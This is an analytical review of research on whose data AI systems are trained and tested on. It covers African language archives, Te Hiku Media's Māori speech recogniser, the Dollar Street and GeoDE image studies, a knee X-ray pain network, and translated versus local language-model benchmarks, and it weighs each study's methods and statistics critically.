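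### Who holds the records, and on what terms

*How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* (Okorie and Marivate, 2024) describes African state institutions, public broadcasters and news companies as major holders of language data, but developers can't necessarily use that data. When researchers asked South Africa's public broadcaster for local-language material, it replied that they would need a licence first because models trained on the material could make money. Researchers also lost access to JW300, a collection of religious translations in more than 300 languages, when its copyright holder withdrew it. Okorie and Marivate say this had a major impact on work on African languages.

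Open licences solve the access problem but create others. The MakerereNLP project collected East African text and speech, some of it from volunteers, and released it under a licence that allows commercial use if users credit the source and share any adapted data on the same terms. A company could therefore use the data to build a product and sell it to the people who donated their voices. CC0, another standard licence, does not even require credit. A non-commercial licence forbids selling, but Okorie and Marivate doubt that anyone can easily track data once it is inside a model. *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) reports that Togo asked its citizens in October 2026 to contribute texts, recordings and translations for AI models. Togo will also have to choose a licence for this data.

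*Data Curation and AI* (2026), from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, says that AI systems do not create discrimination on their own but may inherit it from how people collect, select, label, document and reuse data. It applies this popular argument to gender. Women do a lot of Africa's farm work, but unequal access to phones and formal identification limits how much of their activity is recorded. A credit-scoring program might then treat the results of these unequal conditions as signs of financial risk.

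CIPIT reviewed existing literature and did not measure any system. It presents its examples as possible pathways, not as proof that every system behaves this way. Toronto's alphabetical class lists contradict the strong form of its thesis. But CIPIT usefully distinguishes an imbalance in a dataset from the unequal access that produced it. Better sampling or labelling may fix the imbalance but will not fix the unequal access.

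Publishing local records may not be enough either if nobody finds them. In allAfrica's *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* (2026), Hezron Ochiel counted 1,083 citations in answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to questions about humanitarian crises in ten African countries. Only 5.5% were to organisations based in the country concerned, while 68.8% were to UN agencies or other multilateral bodies. Kenyan organisations received 31 of the 60 local citations. None of the 100 citations about the Democratic Republic of the Congo was to a Congolese organisation.

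Ochiel's count measures which sources chatbots cite, not what they were trained on. Chatbots typically find the pages they cite by searching the web as they answer, so a model could have learned from thousands of Congolese documents and still cite UNICEF. The count also doesn't show how many suitable local sources existed, or whether the answers were wrong. Ochiel asked every question in English, which presumably put French-speaking countries at a disadvantage, and could not capture all the sources on some platforms. The count does show that local organisations can be almost absent from the sources that chatbots show readers, and new training data alone would not necessarily change that.

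### Te Hiku Media's Māori speech recognition

Te Hiku Media, a radio station belonging to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, has been recording Māori speech since 1990. According to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, wanted in 2016 to interview native speakers in their nineties and show learners a transcript alongside each interview. Few people knew the language well enough to transcribe the interviews. A speech recogniser could do it, but training one required speech that people had already transcribed.

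Many learners could read Māori aloud even if they could not transcribe it, so the radio station Te Hiku wrote sentences covering all the sounds of the language and asked people to record themselves reading them. It offered $5,000 to the community group that submitted the most recordings. In ten days, about 2,500 people sent in some 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours. The station also had 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio from native speakers, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Te Hiku built on an existing open-source model to make a speech recogniser that was 86% accurate.

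*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data later grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and that word error rate on Te Hiku's own test fell from 27% to 10%. The 86% for the first model doesn't fit with a 27% error rate, so the two figures probably come from different tests. The team also changed to a newer kind of network during this time, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra data alone. By 2024 Te Hiku was reporting 92% accuracy for Māori. Its figure for speech that mixes Māori and English is 82%, according to *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026).

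The team added 930 hours of English so that the recogniser would work in both languages. The next version had a lower overall error rate but began to garble the local dialect. Speakers in the far north often pronounce the written "wh" as "h", so that *whakarongo*, "to listen", sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but the new one turned *whakamua*, "forward", into the meaningless *haka mua*.

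The team suspected that the English data had strengthened the link between the sound and the letter "h". It refused to release the model, then added about 90 hours of recordings with plenty of regional variation and more than 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English. The fault went away, but because the team added both at once, nobody knows which one fixed it. Even so, the case shows the trade-off from the example of regions A and B in a real system. The damage to the dialect was not visible in the average score, and the team's language specialists found it by reading the transcripts.

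Te Hiku also found that a test made by others could give misleading results. FLEURS, a speech benchmark covering 102 languages, consists of sentences translated from Wikipedia. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (2024), Duncan, Leoni and colleagues examined the Māori part and found grammatical errors and misread sentences. It had only four speakers, two of them with poor pronunciation. They built their own benchmark with 37 speakers, including four native speakers born before 1930. Successive models got better on those four native speakers but worse on FLEURS.

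A team relying on FLEURS would have concluded that the models were getting worse. Asonitis and colleagues also used FLEURS for most of the languages they tested, although the faults in its Māori recordings may not occur in the others. Te Hiku's models also did slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on mixed speech. The station accepted this because its main aim was to restore the sound of the old native speakers. Olofsson asks who decides what counts as working, and in this case the station did. A company with more young customers than old ones might reasonably have chosen differently.

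### Does more data help the people who supply it?

Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*, accept that representative data is crucial to making models work in more places. But they argue that collecting it can repeat a colonial pattern, in which poor countries supply the raw material and companies elsewhere keep the profits. They cite Samasource, a data-labelling company whose workers earned about $8 a day while the company made $19 million in 2019. They add that data from poorer countries often records an outsider's view, and that people whose pictures are in datasets frequently did not consent. They want more focus on redistributing power, including the opportunity to lead AI development.

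Like Olofsson's objection about power, this one is not evidence that the resulting models would be less accurate. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development* goes further and counts AI models' growing fluency in Māori as a loss of sovereignty, because it came without Māori oversight.

Te Hiku collects the data but keeps control of it. New Zealand schools once punished and even beat children for speaking Māori, and the share of Māori who spoke the language fell from 90% to 12% within a generation. Jones did not want companies to sell the language back to its speakers. Te Hiku therefore built its own platform instead of uploading its archive to YouTube or Facebook, and told contributors that they still owned their recordings. Its licence requires users to respect Māori values, stay within the bounds of consent and pass any benefits back to Māori people.

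Te Hiku's control over the data probably helped it get the data, too. Contributors told the Pulitzer Center that they trusted the station as a guardian, and Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist, thought that only a Māori organisation could have collected so much so quickly. In *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, announced that it would open archive recordings to Te Hiku, the first time it had done so for AI tools. The terms ban making money from access to the recordings and reusing them in ways the parties have not agreed to, and they require a review of how well the tools handle dialect. RNZ cited Te Hiku's values and its stance on data sovereignty as reasons for working with it.

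Community control also has drawbacks. Te Hiku does not share its benchmark, so outsiders cannot check the 10% error rate. By 2022 no other organisation had used Te Hiku's licence, and it was unclear whether anyone could enforce it. Not every community can follow Te Hiku's example. Māori has an alphabet and word structure similar enough to English for existing tools to work, and enough speakers for a competition. Makah, a language of the Pacific Northwest coast, has about a dozen speakers, and a single word can express a whole English sentence.

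Developers working on smaller languages may be able to use data from related ones. A Cook Islands researcher started from Te Hiku's Māori data and reached roughly 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of Cook Islands recordings. Te Hiku's leaders expect to eventually need large technology companies to put Māori voice assistants on ordinary phones, and they wrote their licence partly to set the terms for working with those companies.

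## Photographs of household objects and X-rays of knees

Te Hiku could check a transcript against what the speaker said. Researchers can check AI's labels for photographs of household objects in a similar way, because the family that owns a bar of soap knows that it is soap. They have measured how much less accurately AI identifies some people's belongings than others', added photographs from neglected places to the training data, and measured the difference again.

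### Soap mistaken for food

An object recogniser lists what a photograph probably shows. Developers usually train it on labelled photographs from the web. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) used Flickr's location records to trace where some of these photographs came from. Three popular collections, including ImageNet, had far too few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia for their populations.

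The team then tested six recognisers, five of them commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon. The test pictures came from Dollar Street, a project in which the Swedish foundation Gapminder photographs the same kinds of everyday things in homes with very different incomes. A recogniser got a picture right if a human judge accepted any of its top five guesses.

All six systems were less accurate on photographs from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with monthly incomes below $50, adjusted for local prices, than for those with incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems mistook soap in a photograph from a Nepalese home for food. Microsoft's guesses included cheese, and Google's included spam.

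DeVries and colleagues looked through the errors and suggested two reasons for them. Some objects look different in poorer homes, and others turn up in unexpected places, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom.

They also blamed the language used to collect images. The makers of most image collections search the web for pictures tagged with words from an English list. When the team searched Flickr for the same nouns in English and in Hindi, it got visibly different pictures. A collection made with English search terms can therefore miss Indian weddings even if the web is full of pictures of them, which supports the claim that bias comes from how people collect data.

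### Fine-tuning on Dollar Street

*The Dollar Street Dataset* (Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, 2022) turned Gapminder's pictures into a training set of 38,479 photographs from 404 homes in 63 countries. Professional and volunteer photographers took the pictures, spending up to a day in each home, often with a local helper. The families consented but received no payment beyond a small gift, such as a family portrait. Gapminder found many of the photographers by advertising internationally and sent some of them to remote areas, so a good part of the dataset shows local life as visitors saw it and is not strictly local data.

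The team tested seven existing networks on 96 kinds of object, counting a classification as correct if the right name was among the network's top five. It then fine-tuned one of them, ResNet, on the training photographs. No family's pictures appeared in both the training and the test data.

| Monthly income of household | Seven existing networks, average | ResNet after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
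| $27–200 | 18.0% | about 75% |
| $200–684 | 34.1% | about 75% |
| $685–1,997 | 44.7% | about 75% |
| $1,998–19,671 | 57.4% | about 75% |

Taken at face value, this corrects the bias almost completely. The 39-point gap between the richest and poorest quarters disappeared, and accuracy didn't fall for anyone.

But the test partly measured naming, because the existing networks could answer only with ImageNet's 1,000 names and the team had to match each Dollar Street topic to one of them. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) gives a similar list of matches, in which "soap for hands and body" becomes "soap dispenser", "toys" becomes "toyshop" and "medication" becomes "medicine cabinet". With matches like these, a network gets no credit for recognising a bar of soap on a ledge. Households with soap dispensers and medicine cabinets are presumably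 richer on average, so the matching would widen the gap. This may be one reason the gap was so much larger here than in the 2019 test, where people judged the answers, although the networks and income brackets also differed.

Fine-tuning teaches a network the naming scheme as well as what the objects look like. Scores for the richest homes also rose by about 18 points, which suggests that a fair amount of the improvement had little to do with poverty.

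Gapminder also tagged objects by their function. In a home where people clean their teeth with a finger, a photograph of a hand may be tagged "toothbrush". DeVries and colleagues had noticed that some "refrigerators" were pots for keeping things cool. A network that correctly answers "hand" is marked wrong, and fine-tuning can raise its score by teaching it to call hands toothbrushes. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) addresses this by giving each photograph two descriptions, so a straw mat filed under "bed" becomes both a "straw mat" and an "object used for sleeping".

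The gain for the poorest homes was still 57 points, over three times that for the richest. But this figure is an unreliable guide to how much better the network would do on a new picture of a stove in Burundi if a person judged the answer.

### GeoDE's paid photographers

For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) instead paid people to photograph the objects around them. More than 4,500 workers, hired through the data company Appen, took 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object, spread roughly evenly over six regions. The pictures cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time. The wording of a label still mattered, because workers sent in too few pictures of stoves until the team explained that any cooking surface counted.

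CLIP, a widely used model trained on captioned web images, recognised 85.8% of the European pictures and 78.7% of the African ones. Regional differences were much larger for some objects. CLIP recognised over 88% of European fences but only 60% of African ones, and 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia. It also tended to mistake Asian houses for religious buildings.

For the training experiment, the team took a network that already extracted visual features from photographs and retrained only its last layer, which turns those features into object names. They trained one version on 38,353 ImageNet pictures. For the other, they replaced 29,820 of these with GeoDE pictures, keeping the total the same.

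| Region | ImageNet only | With GeoDE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% | 24.0 |
| East Asia | 63.3% | 86.4% | 23.1 |
| South-East Asia | 67.3% | 86.5% | 19.2 |
| Americas | 68.6% | 89.1% | 20.5 |
| West Asia | 69.4% | 88.2% | 18.8 |
| Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% | 20.1 |

Scores rose 24 points for Africa and 20 for Europe, even though ImageNet already had plenty of European pictures. So most of the improvement probably came from something other than geography. The new training pictures and the test pictures came from the same pool of workers following the same instructions (one object, well lit, filling at least a quarter of the frame), so a network trained on one would do well on the other wherever the workers lived.

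The gap between Europe and Africa fell from 7.2 points to 3.3, but the relative difference in errors grew. The network made 24% more errors on African pictures than on European ones before the change and 33% more afterwards, because errors fell on both but by a larger proportion on European pictures. Someone in Lagos would be better off with the second network, but it would still serve them less well than someone in Europe.

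Ramaswamy and colleagues knew that the shared method could inflate their results, so they ran two further tests. In one, they added pictures from a single region at a time and used Europe as a control (the Americas in one case). Accuracy rose in Europe too, but it rose more in the region that had supplied the pictures. That extra rise is the paper's best evidence that local content matters, and it had not levelled off when the pictures ran out.

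In the other test, they tried both networks on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs that other photographers had taken for other purposes. Average accuracy on 13 kinds of object rose from 60% to 69%. Accuracy on light fixtures rose from 36% to 63% and on hand soap from 49% to 65%, but it fell slightly on stoves, from 89% to 85%, and on dustbins from 76% to 68%. The average gain of 9 points is much smaller than the 21 points on their own photographs, but it is much more believable because the photographs were not theirs.

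The two collections were poor substitutes for each other. A network needed 3,000 GeoDE pictures to match the accuracy on Dollar Street that it reached with 250 Dollar Street pictures. When tested on GeoDE, a network trained on all 4,788 suitable Dollar Street pictures was less accurate than one trained on 250 GeoDE pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a GeoDE picture is more useful for training. The results also mean that a developer who buys "diverse" data may still have only a proxy for data from the people the product will serve. GeoDE's workers needed a phone that could run Appen's app, whereas Dollar Street includes homes with no internet access. None of GeoDE's six regions includes India.

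### Have newer models closed the gap?

General progress in image classifiers has apparently not narrowed the accuracy gap between richer and poorer households. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well a model will perform on unfamiliar pictures, compared classifiers on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. The better models were more accurate on belongings from both richer and poorer households, but improved more on those from richer ones. The test covered incomes from $210 to $1,841 a month, which leaves out nearly all of the poorest quarter in the 2022 experiment.

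*Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) also cites research in which CLIP was less accurate on photographs from lower-income households. But CLIP is several years old, and people now often ask a large general-purpose chatbot what is in a photograph. These chatbots may have a smaller gap, which neither of these results would show.

Image generators show a related problem. *GeoDiv* (2026) examined pictures that four generators made of ten kinds of thing, such as houses and cars, in 16 countries. The newer generators produced less varied objects and backgrounds. Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia consistently scored low for wealth and upkeep. One generator, FLUX.1, made everything look more affluent but also more alike. An AI model did the scoring, so bias in how that model judges poverty could have influenced the results.

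### Pictures chosen by people of each culture

There is no correct picture of "a family eating together, in Nigeria" to compare a generated image against, so asking Nigerians is a better test than asking an AI model. Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024), in *SCoFT*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on images chosen by local people, then asked people in five countries to judge the results.

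The researchers first built a small collection called CCUB. For each country, they recruited at least five people who had lived there for at least five years and asked each to supply 20 to 30 captioned pictures on subjects such as food, clothing, buildings and religion. The totals ranged from 134 pictures for Mexico to 189 for China. Some were the contributors' own photographs, but others were links from Google searches. For those, the contributors supplied the choice of picture and the description, which a web crawler cannot do.

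A generator fine-tuned on so few pictures tends to copy them. The SCoFT method tries to prevent this and to get more out of each picture:

1. It pairs each contributor's detailed caption with a plain caption written by a program, and penalises the generator for treating the two very differently. This makes it harder to memorise one picture per caption.
2. It has the original Stable Diffusion produce its own versions of each local picture, with the same layout.
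3. It adjusts the generator so that its output moves closer to the local picture and further from Stable Diffusion's versions. Comparisons use general visual features, since matching individual pixels would again encourage copying.

The generator's stereotypes thus become examples of what to avoid. Training took about two and a half hours per country on one graphics processor.

Fifty-one people, each with at least five years' experience of one of the countries, then ranked four pictures at a time from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Four versions of the generator had each made one of the pictures from the same prompt.

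| Version | Represents the culture | Avoids stereotypes | Avoids offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 3.07 | 2.98 | 3.07 |
| Fine-tuned on CCUB, with the penalty on copying | 2.56 | 2.66 | 2.59 |
| Full SCoFT | 1.84 | 1.91 | 1.78 |

The local pictures helped. Raters found the simpler fine-tuned version less offensive than the original 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the larger improvement in the table, from the second row to the third, came from changing the training method while keeping the same pictures. Both Gebru's and LeCun's sides of the PULSE dispute could cite these results.

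Raters in every country ranked the original last. Under one method of combining the rankings, Indians preferred a version without the step that uses Stable Diffusion's own pictures as bad examples, but a second method showed no such exception.

Rankings are relative, so SCoFT's pictures may have been good or merely better than the others. The experiment also had no control model fine-tuned on equally attractive pictures chosen by outsiders. Liu and colleagues noticed that their method tended to make scenes look more modern, and raters may have rewarded that more than any cultural detail. Still, a large part of the objection to these pictures is that they show people as permanently poor and old-fashioned.

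The improvement did not show up in an automatic test that uses CLIP to score how well a picture matches its prompt. The original generator scored slightly higher, at 0.813 against 0.799. Liu and colleagues concluded that the score was unsuitable for judging culture because CLIP shares many of Stable Diffusion's biases. Te Hiku had a similar experience with FLEURS.

Liu and colleagues trained a separate version of the generator for each country. This avoids the trade-off between regions A and B, because Nigerian pictures cannot worsen the Korean version, but someone has to specify the country. They did not focus on what the generator should draw when the prompt is just "a person".

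### What the X-ray grade missed

The problems so far have come mostly from missing pictures. In the knee study, the X-rays were available, and the question was whether doctors were grading them by the right standard. The study compares groups within the United States rather than cultures, but the standard was a borrowed label of the kind described at the start.

Osteoarthritis wears down the joints. Black Americans who have it in the knee report more pain than white Americans whose X-rays look equally bad. The usual measure of how bad an X-ray looks is the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a scale from 0 to 4 developed decades ago in white British populations. If the grade captures all the damage, the extra pain must come from something outside the knee, such as stress, and knee surgery would not be the obvious treatment.

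Pierson and colleagues considered another possibility, that the grade overlooks real damage. The ethics paper *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* singles out their 2021 study for using AI to remedy a health disparity, when most of the debate had been about AI making disparities worse.

They used X-rays and pain questionnaires from 4,172 patients who had the disease or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network on 2,877 of these patients to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient had reported in that knee. Then they tested it on the other 1,295.

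On a 100-point scale, Black patients' average pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The difference was 9.7 points among patients with the same severity grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same severity score from the network. Severity therefore accounts for 9% of the original difference when measured by the grade and 43% when measured by the network. The network's score also accounted for more of the differences in pain by income and education than the grade did.

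| Difference in pain between | Accounted for by grade | Accounted for by network |
|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher incomes | 16% | 32% |
| Patients without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

More than half of the racial difference remained, and stress or other outside causes may well explain it. The network also predicted individual patients' pain poorly, accounting for 16% of the variation between patients, compared with 10% for the grade.

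The grade's inventors looked only at white British knees, but that may be only part of why it failed. Another standard X-ray score, based on the narrowing of the joint, accounted for just 6% of the racial difference. Scores from MRI scans, which were available for about a fifth of the observations, accounted for 2%, while the network accounted for 52% on the same observations. Human checklists in general may miss whatever the network found, which Pierson and colleagues could not identify.

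The choice of measure could affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to have a knee replacement. In a simulation that required both severe pain and severe damage, replacing the grade with the network's score raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%. The simulation kept the total number of "severe" knees the same, so other knees were no longer counted as severe. Nobody has shown that the patients who would newly qualify would recover better than those they would replace.

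### Could the network have cheated?

A neural network can find clues in an X-ray that have nothing to do with the disease. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which researchers used X-rays from the same database to "predict" whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. Given X-rays from one patient who avoided beans and one who did not, the network correctly picked out the one who avoided them 63% of the time, and for beer the figure was 73%.

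Knee X-rays do not show what people eat, so the network must have picked up other patterns that correlated with diet. A network trained to predict pain could do the same. For instance, if one clinic had more Black patients and more patients in pain, the network could learn to recognise that clinic's X-ray machine and appear to explain the racial difference in pain.

Pierson and colleagues tested for this by training on four of the study's five sites and testing on the fifth, for each site in turn. The network then accounted for an average of 31% of the racial difference in pain, noticeably less than the earlier 43% but still more than the grade's 7%. This suggests the network wasn't relying only on features specific to the sites it was trained on. Its score also still predicted pain among patients of the same race, income group and education.

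They also offered a heatmap, which showed the network giving the most weight to the joint. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, the network that predicted bean-eating came with similar maps, and they were spurious.

All five sites belonged to one American research project, so a test on patients from elsewhere would be more convincing. Such tests are rare in this field. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a review of 33 studies on a related task, found that 97% had trained their models on this database and only 27% had tested them on outside data.

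### Missing examples and wrong labels

Pierson and colleagues trained their network to predict patients' pain instead of a doctor's grade, and they used a fairly mixed group of patients, 17% of whom were Black. To separate the effects of these two changes, they retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with networks trained on samples of the same size that excluded other patients instead.

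The network trained without X-rays of Black patients' knees accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial difference as the grade did, compared with 4.9 times for the networks trained on racially mixed samples.

| What the measure is based on | Approximate share of racial difference accounted for |
|---|---|
| Doctors' grade | 9% |
| Patients' pain, no Black patients in training | 21% |
| Patients' pain, mixed patients in training | 44% |

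Correcting the label therefore helped somewhat even without adding new kinds of patients, and also adding the missing patients roughly doubled the effect. Removing low-income patients, or patients without degrees, had similar results.

If the team had kept the old label and only added Black patients, a network that learned to grade their X-rays perfectly would have reproduced the old grade. It would still have accounted for 9% of the difference, however many patients it was trained on.

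A shortage of photographs of African fences is easier to find and fix than a wrong label. A developer can spot the shortage by checking where the pictures came from, anyone with a phone can take more, and almost everyone will agree that they show a fence. Counting the patients in a medical database by race would not have revealed what was wrong with the grade given to knee X-rays. Pierson and colleagues found the problem only because somebody had also asked the patients how much their knees hurt.

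## Translated exams used in place of local ones

Developers of language models often borrow exams from another population, as doctors did with the knee X-ray grade. A popular one is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. It has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, all from English-language sources.

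Translating MMLU is cheap, and developers can compare scores across languages because the questions are the same. One team used ChatGPT to translate it into 26 languages, OpenAI paid professionals to translate it into 14, and another team used the translation service DeepL for 20 European languages. If a model scores 80% in English and 60% in Yoruba, the 20-point gap seems to directly measure how much worse the model serves Yoruba speakers.

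### American questions in other languages

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators read 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject, and mark those that need knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators marked it.

By this standard, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. Of those that needed geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the cultural labels and African cultures for 1.1%. Nearly three quarters of the questions on Western culture were about the United States.

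Translation leaves all of this in place. One set of questions is about "moral standards in the US" in every language. A developer could therefore raise a model's Yoruba score by teaching it more American law, which would do little for Yoruba speakers in Nigeria.

But questions counted in the 28% can still be useful outside America. The definition is broad enough to cover over 80% of the philosophy questions, and Nigerian universities presumably also teach Kant. Annotators also marked far more questions as culturally sensitive in the humanities (68%) than in science, technology and mathematics (about 3%).

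### Do these questions change the rankings?

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each of 42 languages, first on the whole sample and then on the sensitive and neutral questions separately. An average of 3.4 models changed rank on the neutral questions, by a total of 3.7 places, compared with 5.7 models and a total of 7.3 places on the sensitive questions. They conclude that translated MMLU distorts rankings.

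This comparison exaggerates the effect of culture. Neutral questions make up 72% of the whole sample, so a ranking based on them was bound to resemble the overall ranking. The sensitive set is also smaller, with 792 questions compared with 2,058 neutral ones. For a model that gets 60% right, chance typically moves the score by about 1.7 percentage points on the sensitive set and 1.1 on the neutral set, which is enough to make similar models swap places more often on the sensitive set. The sets also differ in subject. Humanities questions make up 56% of the sensitive set, while science, technology and mathematics make up 45% of the neutral one. A model that is relatively good at history would therefore move up on the sensitive questions even if it had no cultural advantage.

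Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Gold vs. Translation*, with equal numbers of sensitive and neutral questions. They ranked 29 models on each set, in English and five Nordic and Baltic languages, and measured agreement with Kendall's tau. This is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was between 0.91 and 0.94, so only about 12 to 18 of the 406 possible pairs changed order.

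That agreement is partly due to the choice of models, which ranged from 360 million to 123 billion parameters. Almost any test will rank the largest above the smallest. Still, the evidence that MMLU's sensitive questions change its rankings is much weaker than the evidence that those questions are mostly about America. Both sets of questions come from the same exam, so their agreement shows only that models that know more in general also know more about America, not that they know more about Sweden.

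### Errors in translation

A translated exam can also contain translation errors. Singh and colleagues translated exam questions with Google Translate and paid professionals to check the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions. The professionals edited 38.5% of the questions they reviewed, though some of these edits only made the wording more natural.

Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026), in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, audited DeepL's translations of MMLU and four other tests into 20 European languages. The worst translations were of HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Of its 10,042 questions, 327 had blank answer options in at least one language, apparently because DeepL had trouble with sentence fragments. An automatic score of translation quality was highest for German, Danish and Swedish and lowest for Latvian, so worse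 translation may partly explain a model's lower marks in Latvian.

Even one mistranslated option can change a multiple-choice question, as Barth and Rehm (2025) point out in *Multilingual European Language Models*. Such errors often lower scores. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) found in *MultiLoKo* that using machine translation instead of human translation substantially lowered the scores of all the models they tested.

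But in Yoruba, Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the strongest models at the time, did significantly better on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones. The researchers suggest that the models had learned Yoruba largely from machine-translated text. If so, the training data and the test had the same faults, and the models scored higher because they had learned them. This resembles the invented case in which developers copied both region B's labels and its answer key from region A.

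### Do people agree with the scores?

One way to choose between a translated exam and a local one is to check which better predicts people's preferences among models. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 models' test results with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The paper measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

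| Test in Chinese | Origin | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| CMMLU, a general exam | Chinese exams | 0.68 |
| MMLU | Machine translation | 0.47 |
| Global MMLU | Translation with human checks | 0.49 |
| ARC, science questions | Translation | 0.82 |
| MGSM, mathematics problems | Translation | 0.86 |
| XQuAD, questions about a passage | Translation | 0.11 |

Wu and colleagues conclude from the first three rows that local benchmarks are crucial. But the two best predictors were translated tests, so translation can't be the whole problem. Wu and colleagues think reasoning tests depend less on language, so translation harms them less. The visitors may also have cared more about reasoning than about local knowledge. Their most common requests were for help with writing, followed by commonsense reasoning and programming.

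With only 30 models, both correlations are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.84, and 0.49 with anything from 0.16 to 0.72. These ranges overlap a lot, but that doesn't settle the matter, because both exams ranked the same models, which makes the comparison more precise than the separate ranges suggest. The gap of about 0.2 is probably real if the two exams agree closely with each other but could easily be chance if they don't, and Wu and colleagues do not report how closely they agree. The difference between 0.47 and 0.49, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that human translation helps, is far too small to support any conclusion.

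For Korean, *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) cites correlations with human rankings of 0.94 for KMMLU, a Korean exam, and 0.86 for translated MMLU, but does not give the number of models. If there were ten, the plausible ranges would be roughly 0.76 to 0.99 for KMMLU and 0.50 to 0.97 for translated MMLU. The local exam has the higher correlation, as in Chinese, which is mildly encouraging for local exams, but the translated exam also tracked human rankings fairly well.

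Son, Lee and colleagues (2024) built *KMMLU* from 35,030 questions in Korean civil-service, professional and university-entrance exams. When they examined a sample of 450, only 20.4% needed specifically Korean knowledge, such as how to brew traditional rice wine or what caused a gas explosion in Daegu. Most of the others tested subjects such as engineering and mathematics, which are much the same everywhere.

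### Predicting local scores from translated ones

Strong models tend to do well on every test, so scores on two tests can correlate even if the tests have little in common. Similarly, children's shoe sizes predict reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Once you know a child's age, shoe size adds almost nothing to the prediction.

Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked whether a translated exam predicts a local score better than one could from general facts about the model. They call this incremental proxy validity. They paired DeepL translations of MMLU with locally made tests in the same language, seven pairs in all, and gave both to 29 models. For each pair, they did the following:

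1. They predicted each model's local score from its size and its score on Belebele, a reading test in the same language. Belebele supplies a passage with each question, so it measures language skill more than knowledge.
2. They calculated how much of the variation in local scores this prediction explained.
3. They added the translated MMLU score to the prediction and calculated how much more it explained.
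4. They checked whether the improvement depended on the choice of models, by resampling the 29 models 5,000 times and by leaving out each of 17 model families in turn.

The first prediction is *y* = *a* + *bs* + *cr*, where *y* is the local score, *s* is the logarithm of the model's size, and *r* is its reading score. The second adds a term *dx*, where *x* is the translated exam score. If *d* is close to zero, the translated exam adds little to the prediction.

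The local tests included Skolprov, which combines Sweden's university entrance exam with licensing exams for professions such as medicine and pharmacy, and SwedishFacts, which has questions about people and events in Sweden. There were also Estonian school exams, Danish citizenship and residence tests, and a quiz from Norway's public broadcaster, NRK.

| Local test | Questions needing local knowledge | Agreement of rankings (tau) | Variation explained by size and reading | After adding translated MMLU | Share of the remainder explained |
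|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | 14% | 0.89 | 85.6% | 98.4% | 89% |
| School exams (Estonian) | 45% | 0.88 | 95.4% | 97.9% | 53% |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 69% | 0.87 | 89.0% | 96.5% | 69% |
| NRK quiz (Norwegian) | 86% | 0.85 | 93.4% | 97.5% | 62% |
| Citizenship tests (Danish) | 95% | 0.82 | 95.1% | 96.0% | 18% |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 17% | 0.72 | 81.8% | 87.7% | 32% |
| SwedishFacts | 98% | 0.51 | 35.3% | 38.8% | 5% |

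The last column, calculated from the study's figures, is the fairest comparison. Adding the translated exam improved the prediction for SwedishFacts by 3.5 percentage points and for the Estonian school exams by only 2.4, but the Estonian prediction already left very little unexplained.

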